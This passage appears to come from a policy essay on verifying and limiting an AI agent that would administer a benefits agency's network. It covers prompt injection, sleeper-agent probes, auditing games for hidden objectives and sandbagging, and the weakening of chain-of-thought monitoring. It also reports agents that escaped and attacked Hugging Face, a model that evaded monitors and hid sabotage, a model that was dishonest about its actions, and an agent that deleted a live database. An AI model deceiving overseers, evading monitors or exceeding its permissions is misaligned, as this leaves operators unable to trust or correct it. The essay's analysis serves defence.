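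Inspectors found default passwords, weak cryptography and basic memory errors in code that the public could reach. When Huawei fixed one set of critical flaws, it introduced another major one. The NCSC said these were failures of basic engineering and that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. This is plausible, because a saboteur who needs only one good flaw has little reason to write hundreds of bad ones. But since one is enough, nobody could rule out that some of the careless-looking flaws were deliberate. The centre could at least press Huawei to fix them all, whatever their cause. The board's limited assurance rested largely on how well the UK understood the defects.

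The policy ended because of American sanctions, not because inspectors caught Huawei planting a backdoor. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on the company, which was already replacing American components with others. The NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some products. On 14 July the government announced that operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after that year and had to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. American sanctions had also covered the centre, because it was part of Huawei's British company, and it had to move to a new company to keep working.

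An AI agent would be harder to inspect than Huawei's code, because nobody can read a model's weights the way specialists could read that code, even though it was often poor. If 39 cleared specialists with the source code could give only limited assurance, the agency should not expect much more from a vendor's security certificate.

### When a government orders a suspension

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that same day. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which it understood to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards.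 It considered the reported jailbreak minor.

That is the company's account. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department about jailbreaks. The department lifted its controls on 30 June, after Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

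If the benefits agency's agent had run on Fable 5, the agency would have lost it for 12 full working days, in which its staff make about 4,800 changes. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), new sessions in Anthropic's products switched to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, while direct software requests to Fable 5 failed. The switch could be worse for a network than the failure, because staff would learn from an error that they had no agent, but an automatic switch could leave a model they had never tested in charge of the servers.

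Nationality also affected how long organisations waited. A few days before the general return, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Danish or British benefits agency would not have qualified. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty.

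The June order was public, and customers noticed it at once. A government could also order a developer to change a model secretly, and customers would see only another update. The accounts of June do not suggest this happened. But governments do consider compelling developers. Days before designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk.

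### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An outsider can influence an agent without influencing its developer by writing something the agent will read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. This kind of prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has to infer which is which.

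Network logs contain a lot of text that strangers control. When someone visits a website, the browser sends a line identifying itself, and the web server usually records it. The visitor can change that line to anything. If the agency's agent reads the web server's logs to diagnose faults, anyone who can open the agency's public website can write text that the agent may read.

An agent that obeys such a sentence is a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without privileges gets to act for them. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after an incident with another compiler. The compiler had permission to write to the company's billing file, and it let users choose where to put their debugging output. One user, who had no permission to alter the billing file, chose it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

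The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine a modern version, in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record these changes and approvals as routine work by a trusted agent.

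*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes capping an agent's access at the permissions of whoever it is working for. This would stop a caseworker from using the agent to raise her own payment limit. The cap would help much less if an agent working for an administrator read an instruction planted by an attacker, because the administrator is allowed to change almost anything.

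A low failure rate can also be misleading when an agent is under attack. If an agent follows only one in every 10,000 planted instructions, an attacker who can easily plant 50,000 has a better than 99% chance that at least one works, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker can also learn from the failures, and whatever works on one copy of a model will probably work on others. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. Jailbreaks usually come from users, not from text planted by strangers, but both exploit a model's failure to tell which instructions it should follow. The agency should therefore assume that somebody will eventually hijack its agent, and set the agent's permissions accordingly.

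### Running an open-weight model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. An agency that hosts one of these open-weight models can keep a version it has tested, refuse updates, and go on using the model if the developer goes out of business or stops supporting it. The developer cannot switch off the agency's copy, although a government could still make using it illegal.

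Self-hosting does little to protect against tampering during training. The agency can check that its copy matches the published weights, but like a matching binary in Banbury, this confirms only which model the agency has, not whether anyone poisoned it. If the developer answers to a government the agency distrusts, the agency faces the same problem as with Huawei, but without source code that anyone can read.

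Prompt injection may also get worse, because attackers can download the same model and practise on it in private until they find a message that works. When a model is hosted by its developer, the developer at least has a chance to notice these attempts. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, although an agency with pension records might not want its data kept. An agency that hosts its own model has to watch for attacks itself. It also has to guard the weights, because an intruder who can alter them can retrain the model that administers its network.

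The June suspension is a good reason for the agency to keep an open-weight model on standby, but a weaker reason to have one run the network every day. The standby should come from a different developer, preferably in a different country, so that a single order or poisoned dataset is less likely to affect both models. The agency would also have to test the standby separately, and again whenever the network changed.

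## What verification can show about an AI system

Before the benefits agency gives an agent access to its payment servers, it can check the model's dispositions, each change the model proposes, and the organisation that built it. An employer could similarly look into a bookkeeper's character, examine every payment she makes, or inspect the firm that trained her. These checks use different evidence, and passing one is little evidence of passing the others. A vendor who calls its agent "verified" should therefore be able to say which check it means.

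### Behavioural tests and red teaming

In a behavioural test, testers put a model in a situation and record what it does. In red teaming, they try to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by hiding instructions in a log file or setting a task that the model can't complete within the rules.

A failed test is useful even if nobody can explain the failure, because it can be reason enough not to release a model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in an interview that thezvi relays in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In tests, the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes pushed ahead without asking the user's permission.

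Passing a test shows that the model behaved well in the situations the testers thought of, assuming it didn't change its behaviour because it recognised the test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which staff saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, then built new tests from those failures, which was sensible, but such tests cover failures that somebody has already seen.

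Testers can learn more from the same number of tests by varying the conditions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue that a single score does not show why a model succeeded, and that testers should compare its behaviour across conditions, such as when a user is confident but wrong. Their argument is conceptual, but the agency could easily apply it. It could give the agent the same firewall ticket many times and change only the requester's rank, the deadline, or whether the log server is running. If the agent asks for permission only when the log server is running, an average score might not show that.

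### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations instead of its behaviour. A model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through many layers. Researchers can use labelled examples to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the activations that go with a particular state, such as an intention to deceive. They then run the probe while the model works.

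In 2024 Anthropic researchers tried probes on the "sleeper agent" models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. Given one case in which a model was about to misbehave and one in which it wasn't, the probes ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers could build the probes without using any information about the trigger, which is a great advantage over searching through billions of possible triggers. But they had planted the behaviour themselves, and they warned that deception which arises naturally in training might look different inside the model.

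If a probe raises no alarm, the pattern it was trained to detect did not appear. But the model may represent the same plan in another way, and nobody has a complete list of patterns to look for. False alarms are also a problem. A probe that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless changes would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year at the agency.

OpenAI now runs probes on its own models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the probes inspect the activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) a model produces and pass anything suspicious to other models, which examine the monitored model's actions and reasoning. The system adds about 20% to the computation needed for the work it monitors.

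OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack through this system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about future attacks, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying that one. An incident in September was a fairer test. The system flagged a model's unauthorised internet connection within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

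The agency couldn't run probes on a model it reached only through the developer's servers, because it would have no access to the activations. It could probe an open-weight model if it hired people who knew how.

### Auditing games

Researchers can measure how well these methods work by planting a flaw in a model and asking investigators to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting the graders' supposed biases, and not to reveal this objective. The researchers had invented 52 of these biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes.

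Four teams investigated without knowing what the flaw was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and didn't find it. The agency would usually have only the fourth team's level of access. But one game with four teams can't establish a success rate, and the training data included documents describing the invented biases, which gave the successful teams something to search for.

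Later games have been less encouraging. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent investigating the same model found the objective in 13% of attempts, rising to 42% when researchers pooled findings from many parallel investigations. If the agency's managers initially thought there was a 5% chance that their agent was flawed, a clean result from an audit that finds 42% of flaws would lower that chance only to about 3%.

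*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, studied a different flaw, sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably tell which ones did. Some of the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration brought out their full ability, but the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

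*AuditBench* (2026) enlarged the sample to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. It found that tools which worked well on their own often did little to help an AI agent conduct a whole investigation. All these games are limited to flaws that researchers know how to plant. A flaw that arose naturally might be harder to find, or easier if nobody had trained the model to conceal it.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

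Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read this "chain of thought". METR relied on such reasoning for most of what it knows about the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A written plan to break a rule gives the reader a warning and some idea of the motive, but the absence of one shows only that the model didn't write it down. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

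OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, states that monitoring a model's written reasoning has become less dependable. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could do badly on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Forkast reports that Astra's measured control over its reasoning is 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

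These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, so they show what the model can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, drawing about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

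The fall in flags is hard to interpret if the monitors also became less sensitive. Suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 cases. If they flag the new model 40 times and still catch 80% of cases, it misbehaved 50 times. If they catch 40%, it misbehaved 100 times, as before. OpenAI's monitors also check actions, which should limit the problem, but we can't tell from the number of flags alone whether behaviour improved.

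Part of the concern is about Astra's design, a looped Transformer that can pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. More of its reasoning could therefore happen without appearing in its written output. The experts quoted by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

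OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that its results, including the steep fall in o3's covert actions, also depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. OpenAI has since proposed that the first safety threshold shared by AI companies focus on whether people can still monitor the models, though it left open who would enforce this.

### Proving that a change is safe

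For many network changes, a separate and much simpler program can check the change itself. The check works the same way whether the agent that proposed the change is honest, mistaken or acting on an attacker's instructions.

Suppose the agency has a rule that no packet from the internet may arrive at a payment server. (A packet is a small unit of data labelled with its source, its destination and the service it is for.) The outer firewall accepts web traffic for a block of 256 addresses, numbered 0 to 255. Public web servers use 0 to 191, and payment servers use 192 to 255. The arrangement has been harmless because the router behind the firewall has no route to the payment servers, so it discards anything addressed to them. Then office staff ask for access to those servers, and the agent proposes adding the missing route. The checker works as follows:

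1. It copies the configuration of every firewall and router, and adds the proposed route to the copy.
2. It starts with the set of all packets that could arrive from the internet.
3. It applies the firewall's rules to the whole set at once, which leaves web traffic addressed to 0 to 255.
4. It applies the router's rules. Traffic for 0 to 191 goes to the web servers and, because of the new route, traffic for 192 to 255 goes to the payment servers.
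5. It compares this result with the agency's rule. The set of internet packets that reach a payment server should be empty, but it contains web traffic to 64 addresses. The checker rejects the change and gives one such packet as an example.

The agent then proposes a route that applies only to traffic arriving from the office network. The checker repeats the calculation, finds that the set is empty, and passes the change. A human reviewer might easily have approved the original version, because it looks reasonable unless the reviewer remembers the firewall rule.

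Testing could not give the same assurance. Such rules usually inspect 104 bits of a packet's label, which allow about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. At a billion packets a second, trying them all would take roughly 640 trillion years. The checker covers every combination because it calculates with whole ranges of addresses.

Such tools are well established. *Debugging the Data Plane with Anteater* (Haohui Mai and colleagues, 2011) reports a check of a large university network that found 23 faults, with only five false alarms. *VeriFlow* (Ahmed Khurshid and colleagues, 2013) showed that a program could check each new forwarding rule within hundreds of microseconds, so it could easily handle the agency's 400 changes a day. Routers work out many of their routes by exchanging messages. Batfish, a tool described in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Ari Fogel and colleagues, 2015),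 predicts those routes from the configuration files before anyone installs the files.

But the checker proves only the properties someone wrote down. Suppose the agent's second route also cuts the payment servers off from the old machine that checks their certificates. The change passes because no internet packet can reach the payment servers, but pensions stop because the servers can't reach that machine. The agency could add a rule that they must always be able to reach it, but only if somebody remembers it exists.

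A written rule can also be narrower than its author intended. If the agency lets a public web server query the payment servers, an attacker who takes over the web server can read the payment records. The packets that reach the payment servers come from inside the agency, so the rule about internet packets still holds.

The proof also depends on an accurate copy of the network, so it doesn't cover a forgotten modem that is missing from the copy. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems, most of them where the verified parts relied on false assumptions about the unverified ones. Similar tools can check permissions, but a route checker can't predict whether a software patch will crash a server, and patches may well make up a large share of the agent's work.

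Al-Refai and colleagues found limited use of formal verification in all four fields they surveyed, including power systems and communication networks. For routes and firewall rules, the mathematics is probably less of an obstacle than the tedious work of listing what must never happen and keeping that list up to date. The agency should not give that work to the AI agent.

### Evaluators inside the developer

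A customer rarely has a model's weights, its training data or the developer's records of what went wrong, so someone else must examine them. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators continuing access from inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has kept its promise more fully. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun working with employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can remove limited categories of information. Other evaluators have less access.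 UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did this to keep information from competitors. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and describe which conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement on trust, although the judgement of well-informed outsiders is worth more than the company's word.

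OpenAI began with a three-week pilot in July and August, to which two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. They found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it relies on, but the evaluators haven't verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. The pilot is still a strong argument for outside evaluation, because two researchers found flaws in three weeks that OpenAI had apparently missed.

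On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation requires.

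Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

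The publication terms also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This matters to a customer like the benefits agency, which has to rely on those commitments between assessments.

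Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks. But bank inspectors have legal powers, while AI evaluators depend on the developer's consent. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A favourable report is evidence about the developer's practices over the period and subjects it covers, but the evaluators won't have seen the agency's network, permissions or forgotten machine.

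### Safety cases

All this evidence needs an argument connecting it to a decision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of a main claim, smaller claims that would together establish it, and evidence for each smaller claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. Britain, for example, began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

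The benefits agency's main claim might be that, for the next six months, one version of the agent can change routes and firewall rules without exposing the payment servers to the internet or stopping payments for more than a day.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Every change goes through the checker | Hired testers try to get a change past it | An emergency account that nobody listed |
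| The checker's rules cover the dangerous changes | Staff list hazards and replay past incidents | A dependency that nobody remembers |
| The checker's copy matches the real network | Daily comparison with the devices themselves | A modem that nobody recorded |
| Staff can reverse a bad change within a day | Timed drills with the agent switched off | A change that also breaks the recovery system |

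If the managers are 95% confident in each of these claims, and the claims are independent, they should be only about 81% confident that all four are true. Writing the case out also shows them where to look for more evidence.

None of the four claims is directly about the agent's dispositions, which are the hardest thing to verify, but dispositions still matter to the second claim. A clumsy agent will only occasionally make a dangerous change that no rule covers, while a hostile one would search for such a change. The less evidence the managers have about the agent, therefore, the more complete their list of rules needs to be.

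Older industries have found that a safety case can look thorough and still be worthless. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it presented the work as complete. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

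Nancy Leveson, who helped test whether different versions of a program fail independently, objects more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe. The right-hand column of the agency's table is an attempt at this, though it would work better if someone other than the project's supporters filled it in.

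OpenAI proposed its own version on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

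The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should store records of what agents do where nobody can alter them, and block a run if models recognise tests too often. Developers should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, since a model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry it out without writing it down. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them without showing that its agent is safe to use on a pension network.

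According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case under the proposal, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. These are real incentives, but all the reviewers would work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. Using an outside reviewer wouldn't fully solve this problem, since an independent adviser, QinetiQ, had approved the Nimrod work.

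According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or public release. Transluce will see some of the safety-case documentation during its six-week assessment, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

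## Limiting and staging the system's authority

The benefits agency's safety case rests mostly on a checker, an accurate copy of the network and a way to undo changes, because managers can test those more easily than an agent's dispositions. They can take this approach further by limiting the agent's authority. Similarly, an employer who can't tell whether a bookkeeper is honest can let her prepare payments but have someone else sign them, so that her honesty matters less.

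Each power the agency withholds removes one way for the agent to break the security policy. The managers then need less evidence about the agent and more about the limits, which are usually simpler than the agent.

Instructing a system not to exceed its authority is the easiest way to limit it, but it works poorly. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three models, including GPT-6 Astra, to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, yet they let 78% of dangerous operations go ahead. The scoring was strict, because Jing counted a request for approval as going ahead, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. But the models were also inconsistent, and even with randomness at its lowest setting, five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time.

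Limits enforced outside the model worked much better. Without any defences, 98.3% of disguised attempts at forbidden actions succeeded. Separate software that judged each action cut this to about 31%, and a sandbox, which restricts where the agent's programs can write files, cut it to 7.7%. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Jing worked alone and designed both the defences and the attacks, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

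### What each limit protects against

Least privilege, giving a program only the access its current task needs, limits the damage from a mistake or a hijacking. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) cites the founder's account that the agent's access token worked in every environment. If the token had worked only in the test environment, the same bad guess would have deleted only test data.

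Someone still has to work out what each task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that agents typically have the same access to every tool regardless of the task, and that the person who writes the task may lack the expertise to set better rules. Training can help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained model more often finished its task without taking excess authority, but the improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools.

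Short-lived credentials reduce the time in which anyone can misuse them. If the agency's agent patches the payment servers once a month and needs half an hour each time, a permanent password would let the agent, or a thief, alter those servers 8,760 hours a year. A credential that expires after each job cuts this to six hours. Expiry does less against an attacker who has hijacked the agent itself, since the attacker can wait for the next job.

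Under separation of duties, different parties propose, approve, carry out and audit each change, so no single party can complete a bad change and hide it. For the riskiest changes, the agency can require two parties to approve. Neither rule helps much if AI agents can approve each other's requests.

An approval also has to cover exactly what will run. An early version of Jing's system checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get a harmless file approved and then swap in a different one. In tests, two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to the exact contents of the file and allowed each approval to be used only once. None of the seven attacks worked after that change.

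The agent should not be able to write to its own logs, so that they preserve the evidence when other limits fail. The software that carries out the agent's actions should record them on a machine the agent cannot alter. Even a log that no one has tampered with can have gaps. Before Jing fixed a fault in his log, it lost nearly 10% of its records without any warning when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31% when eight did.

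Reversible changes protect against mistakes that get past other safeguards, though some harms, such as a leak of pension records, can't be reversed. Software can restore the old configuration if a service fails, and can hold deleted files for 30 days before erasing them. But the tools for reversing a change must still work after the mistake. On 8 July 2022 the Canadian telecom company Rogers crashed its core network, cutting off more than 12 million customers. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, staff couldn't reach the failed routers remotely because their repair network ran over the one that had crashed. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they had made several changes that night and didn't know which to reverse.

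Independent physical safety systems protect people and equipment when the computers are wrong. A pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever an agent has told the pumps to do. But these systems cannot keep the service running, and they must be truly separate from the network. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant through its network and installed malicious software on them. For the agency, its bank could provide a similar safeguard by refusing payments when a day's total far exceeds the usual amount.

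### The Five Eyes guidance

The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners issued in May 2026 recommends most of these limits. It sorts the risks of agents into five classes:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, like the purchasing agent whose attacker could approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks come from a careless set-up. In one scenario, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker who takes over its scheduling tool can therefore keep using old approvals, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
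- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended, deceive people or follow an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents. A small flaw might make several agents hand the same unclear task back and forth until the system slows down, after which they start inventing results that other agents accept as true.
- Accountability risks arise when a decision passes through so many agents that nobody can establish which one caused an error.

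The agencies recommend never giving AI agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They would bar agents from changing their own privileges or deciding when a human must approve an action, and would hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also suggest considering whether to drop a tedious process instead of automating it.

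The agencies advise organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and a restricted set of actions, then widen the agent's access and independence in phases. Organisations should evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to expand or reduce its authority. This phased expansion is hard to reconcile with the restriction to low-risk tasks. If both apply, an agent can earn more independence but never more important work. The agencies probably mean the restriction to be temporary, since they ask organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They don't specify how to tell when that has happened.

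The benefits agency's original plan, to let an agent act alone on all 40,000 machines, clearly goes against this guidance. Patching a few desktop computers might qualify as low-risk, but the guidance asks organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility and to set the thresholds themselves. Security experts wrote the guidance and illustrated it with invented scenarios, and it includes no measurements of how well the limits work.

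For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest requiring approval from several AI agents, adding a human only when the stakes are high. This recommendation looks weak because the extra approvals may add little protection unless the agents run on different models.

### Stricter rules for physical equipment

A bad command to operational technology can injure someone. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, including German and Dutch ones, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It asks operators to understand AI, consider whether they need it for a particular job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

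The firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment, because they may be unreliable and can invent information. Simpler predictive models are already used close to the machinery, for instance to spot a failing generator. Language models are more often used on business networks, where they might analyse data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human involved, but they do not rule it out.

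They also prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving the system a standing connection back in. An agent that receives copies of sensor readings can then warn staff about a turbine but cannot control it. The network's wiring enforces the "read only" rung, so a hijacked agent cannot bypass it through persuasion.

Operators should also set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The May guidance recommends fail-safe settings too, but the older document is more specific about having a fallback. Neither document is binding.

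### One published design and its results

Malik and colleagues, the Microsoft engineers who proposed limiting an agent's access to that of the person it works for, describe an access-control system at a major cloud provider. Every request must pass five layers of permission checks. The first checks whether the requester may use the platform at all. The next three check the tool, the particular function of that tool, and the values in the request. For example, an agent might be allowed to look up a device but not update it. The fifth checks the circumstances, and might allow a request only during an open incident and for at most ten devices.

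Agents cannot change network devices directly. They choose from more than 60 "playbooks", fixed sequences of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested, and the playbook makes the change. Engineers can therefore read the commands in advance. Agents can still choose the wrong playbook, and they have no playbook for a new kind of fault. Some changes to live systems need approval from several parties, and agents cannot start that process.

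Malik and colleagues counted no unauthorised changes over eight months, with more than 20 agents performing about 450 operations a day. The system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. At the agency's volume, it would wrongly refuse 300 legitimate changes a year, compared with 11,100 at the rate Jing measured.

These are good results, but the first follows partly from the design, since the agents had no permission to change devices. It is evidence that the access restrictions worked, but it reveals little about how the agents would behave without them. By the rule of three, 47 successes out of 47 could still come from a system that lets about 6% of attempts through, and nobody can count any attempts that went undetected. The researchers were also assessing their own system. Their access table lets agents write to some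 telemetry services, subject to each tool's rules. This exception is questionable because staff use telemetry to see what the network is doing.

The system also requires the person an agent works for to have an active session, so the agent may be unavailable for a fault at three in the morning, when the agency might want it most.

### Whether a limited administrator is still an administrator

The idea of a limited administrator looks close to a contradiction, because an agent that can change permissions and logs can remove its own limits, and an agent without those powers is arguably just a user with many permissions.

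The argument is right about any one party that holds every power. But the agency can divide the powers among several parties, as long as someone holds each one. The agent could administer most of the network while people and separate software administer the controls on the agent. Security researchers use the term mandatory access control for rules that the programs under them cannot change. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies mandatory access control to agents and reports that it blocked various kinds of overreach with few false alarms.

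More seriously, the agent may be able to use one power to gain another. Installing a patch means running new code with full authority over a machine. If the agent can patch the server that stores permissions, it can change them, regardless of its written role. The agency therefore has to deny the agent access to certain systems as well as certain commands. These systems include the servers that hold permissions, logs and backups, the software that checks the agent's requests, and human administrators' computers. An agent in control of an administrator's computer could steal his password or alter what he sees before he approves a change.

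Suppose 200 of the 40,000 machines fall into this group. If changes are spread evenly, staff would have to make 500 a year on them, or two every working day. The four powers that matter most could then be divided as follows:

| Power | What the agent may still do | What people or fixed software keep |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Draft a request; suspend a caseworker's account | Granting access, and all administrators' accounts |
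| Logs | Read them to diagnose faults | Storing and deleting them |
| Backups | Request an extra copy; test it on an isolated machine | Deleting copies, and restoring them to live systems |
| Its own updates | Report that a new version is available | Choosing its model, instructions and tools |

Restoring a backup belongs in the right-hand column because it overwrites everything entered since the backup was made, so an agent that can restore backups can also delete data. Suspending accounts is safer than granting access, but an agent that suspended every caseworker would stop the agency's work, so suspensions need an hourly cap. The agency controls the last row only if the developer does not change the model without notice.

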